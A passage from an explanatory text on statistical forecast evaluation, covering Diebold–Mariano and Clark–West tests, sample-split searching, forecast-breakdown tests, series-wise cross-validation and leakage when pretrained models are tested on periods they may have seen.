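A gap at least this large would arise about 22% of the time between equally accurate models. The true statistic is lower still because of month 70, when A's squared error was 6.75 higher than B's. That month gives B its lead, but it also raises the standard deviation to at least 1.4 by itself, which limits the statistic to about 0.9.

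With a standard deviation of 1.0, the same average gap would need 62 forecasts to reach significance. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size, the forecaster would need about 126, or more than ten years of monthly forecasts. Brooks, Burke and Stanescu (2016), in *Finite Sample Weighting of Recursive Forecast Errors*, cite Richard Ashley's similar finding that it typically takes more than 100 forecasts to show that one model is significantly better than another.

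Short tests can produce false findings too. Brooks and colleagues simulated equally accurate forecasts and tested for a difference at the 10% level on the last third of the sample. The test wrongly showed a difference 16% of the time when the whole sample had 25 observations, and 25% of the time when it had 15.

### Nested models and the Clark–West correction

The Diebold–Mariano test has a further problem when one model is a special case of the other. If the larger model's extra coefficients are really zero, the two models make the same forecasts apart from estimation error. As the sample grows, both the difference in their errors and its variance shrink towards zero, so the statistic does not have its usual normal distribution.

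The larger model is also at a disadvantage because it has more coefficients to estimate. The usual critical values therefore make the test reject too rarely, so it often misses predictors that matter. A contributor to *DMARIANO*, a discussion on a statistical software forum, points out that this makes a rejection in favour of the larger model more convincing, at least at short horizons. The contributor also recommends a bootstrap as the most accurate test of equal accuracy in a finite sample.

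Todd Clark and Kenneth West proposed a simple correction. Suppose the smaller model always forecasts zero and is correct, so the outcome is pure noise, ε. If the larger model forecasts ŷ, its squared error is

(ε − ŷ)² = ε² − 2εŷ + ŷ²

The middle term averages zero because nobody can predict the noise. The larger model's squared error is therefore higher by ŷ² on average, which is the squared gap between the two forecasts. Clark and West remove this penalty from the comparison:

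adjusted difference = e_S² − [e_L² − (ŷ_S − ŷ_L)²]

where S is the smaller model, L is the larger one and e is the forecast error. The adjusted difference averages zero if the extra coefficients are zero. The forecaster divides its average by its standard error and rejects the smaller model at roughly the 5% level if the result exceeds 1.645.

The correction can favour a model that forecast worse. Suppose B is nested in A, A's MSFE is 0.25 higher than B's, and the squared gap between their forecasts averages 0.30. The adjusted difference is then −0.25 + 0.30 = 0.05, slightly in A's favour. This would be weak evidence that A's extra terms contain some information, but not a reason to forecast with A.

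Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, draws the same distinction between accuracy at the true parameter values and accuracy at the estimated ones. Researchers who want to know which economic model is correct usually care about the first, and the Clark–West correction is for them. People who make forecasts usually care about the second.

The Giacomini–White test is closer to what the second group needs. It compares complete forecasting methods. With a rolling window, the methods' forecasts remain different even when the models are nested, so the ordinary Diebold–Mariano statistic works with normal critical values, given enough forecasts. This reasoning does not cover an expanding window. The conditional form of the test also checks whether information known at the forecast origin, such as last month's errors, predicts which method will do better next.

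Models can also overlap without either containing the other. An AR(2) and an ARMA(1,1) share an autoregressive term, and if that is the only term that matters, their forecasts differ only by estimation error. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, add a random perturbation to the numerator and denominator of the Diebold–Mariano statistic, so the forecaster does not have to test beforehand whether the models overlap.

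### Overlapping errors at longer horizons

At longer horizons, consecutive forecast errors share some of the same shocks, so a test has less information than it would from the same number of independent errors. The 84-month example has only 13 forecasts 12 months ahead, and the errors of neighbouring forecasts share 11 of their 12 monthly shocks. If the series were a random walk, the 13 squared errors would estimate the MSFE about as precisely as two independent ones.

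The Diebold–Mariano test allows for this by adding covariances to the variance estimate. At a horizon of 2, the estimate is

V = γ₀ + 2γ₁

where γ₀ is the variance of the loss differences and γ₁ is the covariance between neighbouring ones. In a short test, γ₁ can be so negative by chance that V is negative too, which leaves the statistic undefined. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that this happens frequently at sample sizes that forecasters really use. Among the remedies they examined are estimators that cannot be negative.

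Even when V is positive, it may be inaccurate. Brooks and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which the standard test was acceptable for one-step-ahead forecasts when there were more than about 30 of them, but quickly became less reliable at longer horizons. A 12-month test on a seven-year series therefore cannot support a claim of statistical significance, even if the software reports a significant result.

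### Searching for a favourable test period

Trying several starting dates for the test and keeping the most favourable result can also mislead a forecaster. Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, calculated how often this makes useless predictors look significant, using an expanding window and every starting date from 10% to 90% of the way through the sample.

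| Intended rate of false findings | Actual rate, one useless predictor | Actual rate, five useless predictors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.7% | 5.5% |
| 5% | 15% | 22% |
| 10% | 25% | 38% |

False findings are most common with short test periods near the end of the sample. With one useless predictor, even if you try only starting dates between 80% and 90% of the way through the sample, the false-finding rate rises from 5% to more than 10%. Real predictive ability is easiest to detect when the test period starts early, but a late start may be the only way to notice that a predictor has recently stopped working.

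Searching over start dates can change the conclusion in real data. Hansen and Timmermann used the gap between the yields of lower-rated and top-rated corporate bonds to predict monthly US stock returns, and compared the forecasts with the historical average return. T ranged from −6.77 to 2.01 across test start dates from 1934 to 2002, so a researcher could report either that the predictor worked or that it failed.

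The best protection is to fix the starting date before seeing any results. A forecaster who has tried many dates can report the smallest p-value but hold it to a stricter threshold, which with one extra predictor is 1.3% for significance at the 5% level. The stricter threshold does not help if other researchers tried different dates on the same data and published only their successes.

Trying many models on one test period makes it more likely that one will beat the benchmark by luck. If 20 useless models each had an independent 5% chance of beating the benchmark significantly, at least one would do so 64% of the time. The real figure is usually lower because the models face the same shocks, but still well above 5%. Halbert White's reality check corrects for this by resampling the errors of all the models together to estimate how large a lead the best one would gain by luck.

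The correction works only if the forecaster counts every model tried. A forecaster who adds a lag after a poor score, reruns the test and keeps the change if the score improves is fitting the model to the test period, even if each forecast uses only earlier data. After enough rounds, the walk-forward MSFE understates the error on new data as much as the in-sample error does.

### Forecast breakdowns

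A forecaster can also compare a model's forecast errors with its own in-sample errors. Giacomini and Rossi (2005), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2009, built a test on this comparison. For each forecast, they define the surprise loss as

surprise loss = out-of-sample loss − average in-sample loss

where the in-sample average comes from the data used to estimate that forecast's coefficients. The test divides the average surprise loss by its standard error. A result above 1.645 indicates a forecast breakdown at the 5% level, meaning that the model forecasts significantly worse than its fit suggested.

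Overfitting alone produces a positive surprise loss. When k coefficients are estimated once from m observations and the error variance is σ², this loss averages 2kσ²/m, the same gap that AIC's penalty corrects. Giacomini and Rossi subtract an estimate of this amount and show that, in a standard regression, this is equivalent to comparing the forecast errors with in-sample errors that already include AIC's penalty. The corrected test therefore checks whether the model's forecasts were as accurate as its AIC implied.

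Model A shows why the correction matters. A −2ℓ of 230 over 84 months corresponds to an average in-sample squared error of about 0.90, which we can also use as the average for the estimation windows. Its MSFE was 1.50, so the average surprise loss is 0.60. For an expanding window with five coefficients and an error variance of 1, overfitting accounts for

2 × 5 × ln(84/60)/24 = 0.14

and leaves 0.46 unexplained. If the squared errors have a standard deviation of 1.7, the statistic is 1.73 before the correction and 1.33 after it. The uncorrected test reports a breakdown and the corrected one does not.

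Comparing A with B, the other candidate, can help explain the remaining gap. Without month 70, A's MSFE would have been 0.13 higher than expected from its fit and the correction, and B's would have been 0.14 higher. A slightly noisier test period, or chance, would raise both models' errors in this way. Month 70 accounts for the rest of A's excess.

Even the corrected test cannot show whether a breakdown came from a rise in the error variance or a change in the coefficients. If only the variance rose, a forecaster who minimises squared error has no reason to change the central forecast, but the prediction intervals will be too narrow. The test also has little power against small changes in the coefficients. In simulations with one permanent shift in the mean, a standard structural break test detected the shift more often. The breakdown test with a rolling window did better when the mean kept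 switching back and forth.

Giacomini and Rossi applied the test to the Phillips curve, which predicts changes in US inflation from unemployment and past inflation. Using the figures available at the time of each forecast, they found strong evidence of a breakdown at a one-year horizon and little at three months. With revised figures and a longer sample, they found some evidence at one month but none at longer horizons. They also regressed the surprise losses on inflation volatility and measures of the Federal Reserve's behaviour. Some of these variables helped predict when the model would fail, so a forecaster may be able to anticipate some breakdowns.

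### Tracking relative accuracy over time

A single average can hide changes in which model forecasts best. Rossi gives the example of the pound–dollar exchange rate. From 1973, a random walk had a monthly MSFE of 0.0245, compared with 0.0249 for a model based on the difference between British and American interest rates. Standard tests found no significant difference, but the interest-rate model forecast better in the mid-1980s and then lost its advantage.

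Rossi therefore recommends tracking relative accuracy over time. The fluctuation test, which she developed with Giacomini, computes a statistic like Diebold and Mariano's in a moving window of forecasts. It compares the largest value with a critical value that accounts for testing many windows. Another version of the test suits cases where the better model changes once, abruptly.

She also advises against using a test for coefficient breaks instead, because such breaks are neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in accuracy. Suppose a predictor has a constant coefficient of 0.2, the error variance is 1, and the forecaster uses a rolling window of 100 observations. If the predictor's variance is 1, including it lowers the MSFE by 0.04 before estimation error, which adds back about 0.01. If the variance falls to 0.1, the benefit falls to 0.004. Once the window contains only the lower-variance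 data, this is less than the estimation error, so the smaller model forecasts better although no coefficient has changed.

Twenty-four forecasts are too few for the fluctuation test, but a running total of the differences in squared error is still useful. A steady rise means one model is consistently worse, while a single jump, like the one in month 70, points to one bad forecast.

### When a poor score should overturn AIC's choice

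The walk-forward result in the example barely conflicts with AIC, because the two estimates of the difference in MSFE are only about one standard error apart. AIC predicts that A's MSFE will be about 0.04 lower than B's, and in the test it was 0.25 higher, with a standard error of at least 0.29.

A forecaster may not need a statistically significant difference in accuracy to choose between models. Brooks and colleagues cite Inoue and Kilian's argument that significance tests are unnecessary for this purpose, since the forecaster will use the more accurate model whether or not its lead is significant. This makes sense when the walk-forward record is the only evidence. Here AIC is evidence too, and it is usually more precise than the walk-forward record for one-step forecasts from a well-specified model of a stable process.

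A poor score should count for more when there is a specific reason to distrust AIC, such as correlated residuals, a recent break or a horizon of many months. It should also count for more if the model loses at most of the forecast origins and not just in one bad month. If the model is less accurate than the naive forecast over a long test, the forecaster should not use it alone, however low its AIC.

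If the evidence is mixed, the forecaster can average the two models' forecasts. With an average squared gap of 0.30 between the forecasts, an equal-weight average of A and B would have had an MSFE of 1.30, which is 13% below A's and only 4% above B's.

### Starting early and weighting the errors

For very short series, Brooks and colleagues propose starting the test as soon as there are enough observations to fit the largest model, then giving less weight to the early errors because their coefficients are less certain. For a regression, their main method divides each squared error by

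f = 1 + x′(X′X)⁻¹x

where X contains the predictors used for estimation and x contains their values for the forecast. The weights are then rescaled to add up to 1.

A simulation study compared how often the weighted method and a test on the last third of the data identified the correct model from six very different ones. It ran 10,000 simulations for each of several sample sizes. With 15 observations from a random walk with drift, the weighted method was correct almost 95% of the time, compared with about half the time for the test on the last third. By 100 observations, the difference had nearly disappeared.

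Most of the gain came from starting early. Giving all the errors equal weight worked almost as well, probably because f changes little. With three coefficients, f averages roughly 1.5 when there are 6 observations and 1.05 when there are 60, so an error at 6 observations still gets about 70% of the weight of an error at 60.

These simulations measured how often each method found the true model, assuming that the predictors' future values were known. They do not show that an early start gives the best forecasts when none of the candidates is the true model. Ing showed that an early start also penalises large models more heavily.

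### Validation across many series

A forecaster who trains one model on many series can hold back whole series as well as later dates. Cerqueira, Oliveira and Roque (2026) compared this approach with ordinary time-ordered validation in *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting*, using 11 datasets, ten types of neural network and three random seeds. In the main experiment, they withheld 30% of the series from training, so those series were new to the model in the final test.

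The procedures choose each network's settings again within every training fold, much like rerunning AIC at every origin. In the table, estimation error is the average gap between a network's estimated and actual MASE, and regret is the selected network's MASE minus the best network's.

| Validation method | Estimation error | Picked the best network | Regret | Regret with no new series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
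| Time-ordered | 0.109 | 27% | 0.034 | 0.012 |
| One group of series held back | 0.141 | 36% | 0.019 | 0.024 |
| Five-fold across series | 0.124 | 24% | 0.044 | 0.022 |
| Repeated random subsets of series | 0.140 | 30% | 0.016 | 0.020 |
| Repeated bootstrap across series | 0.126 | 15% | 0.019 | 0.019 |

Time-ordered validation estimated the error most accurately, but several other methods selected better networks. Across all methods, the chance of picking the best of the ten networks ranged from 15% to 36%, and regret ranged from 0.016 to 0.044. When the final test included no new series, the chances rose to 27–46%, and time-ordered validation had the lowest regret.

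Picking a network other than the best one often raised the error only slightly. The bootstrap picked the best network less than half as often as the method that held back one group of series, yet both had a regret of 0.019. In the main experiment, time-ordered selection had an average MASE of 0.883 and a regret of 0.034, so always picking the best network would have lowered the error by about 4%.

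The differences between the methods are also uncertain, because 36% is only 12 correct choices out of 33 combinations of dataset and seed, and 15% is only 5. The results suggest holding back some series if the model will forecast new ones. For a fixed collection of series, time-ordered validation is the better choice.

### When a pretrained model has already seen the test period

A walk-forward test of a pretrained model may not be out-of-sample. With a forecast origin of January 2020, the forecaster gives the model only the data up to that month, but the model may already have been trained on later values of the same series. Even if that series was not in the training data, related series that show the effects of the pandemic may have been.

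Few public test datasets have stayed out of every model's training data, so leakage could affect most benchmarks. It could also explain why, in the tests by Ebrahim and colleagues, TimesFM-3 narrowly beat automatic ARIMA on the older M4 series but not on the recent US data. But the two tests used different series, so the comparison does not prove a leak.

Shortening the model's input does not remove what it learned in training. The safest test uses only observations published after the training data's end date. If the developer does not disclose that date, the forecaster can use observations published after the model's release. For a model released in August 2026, a monthly series would provide only three of these by the end of November.
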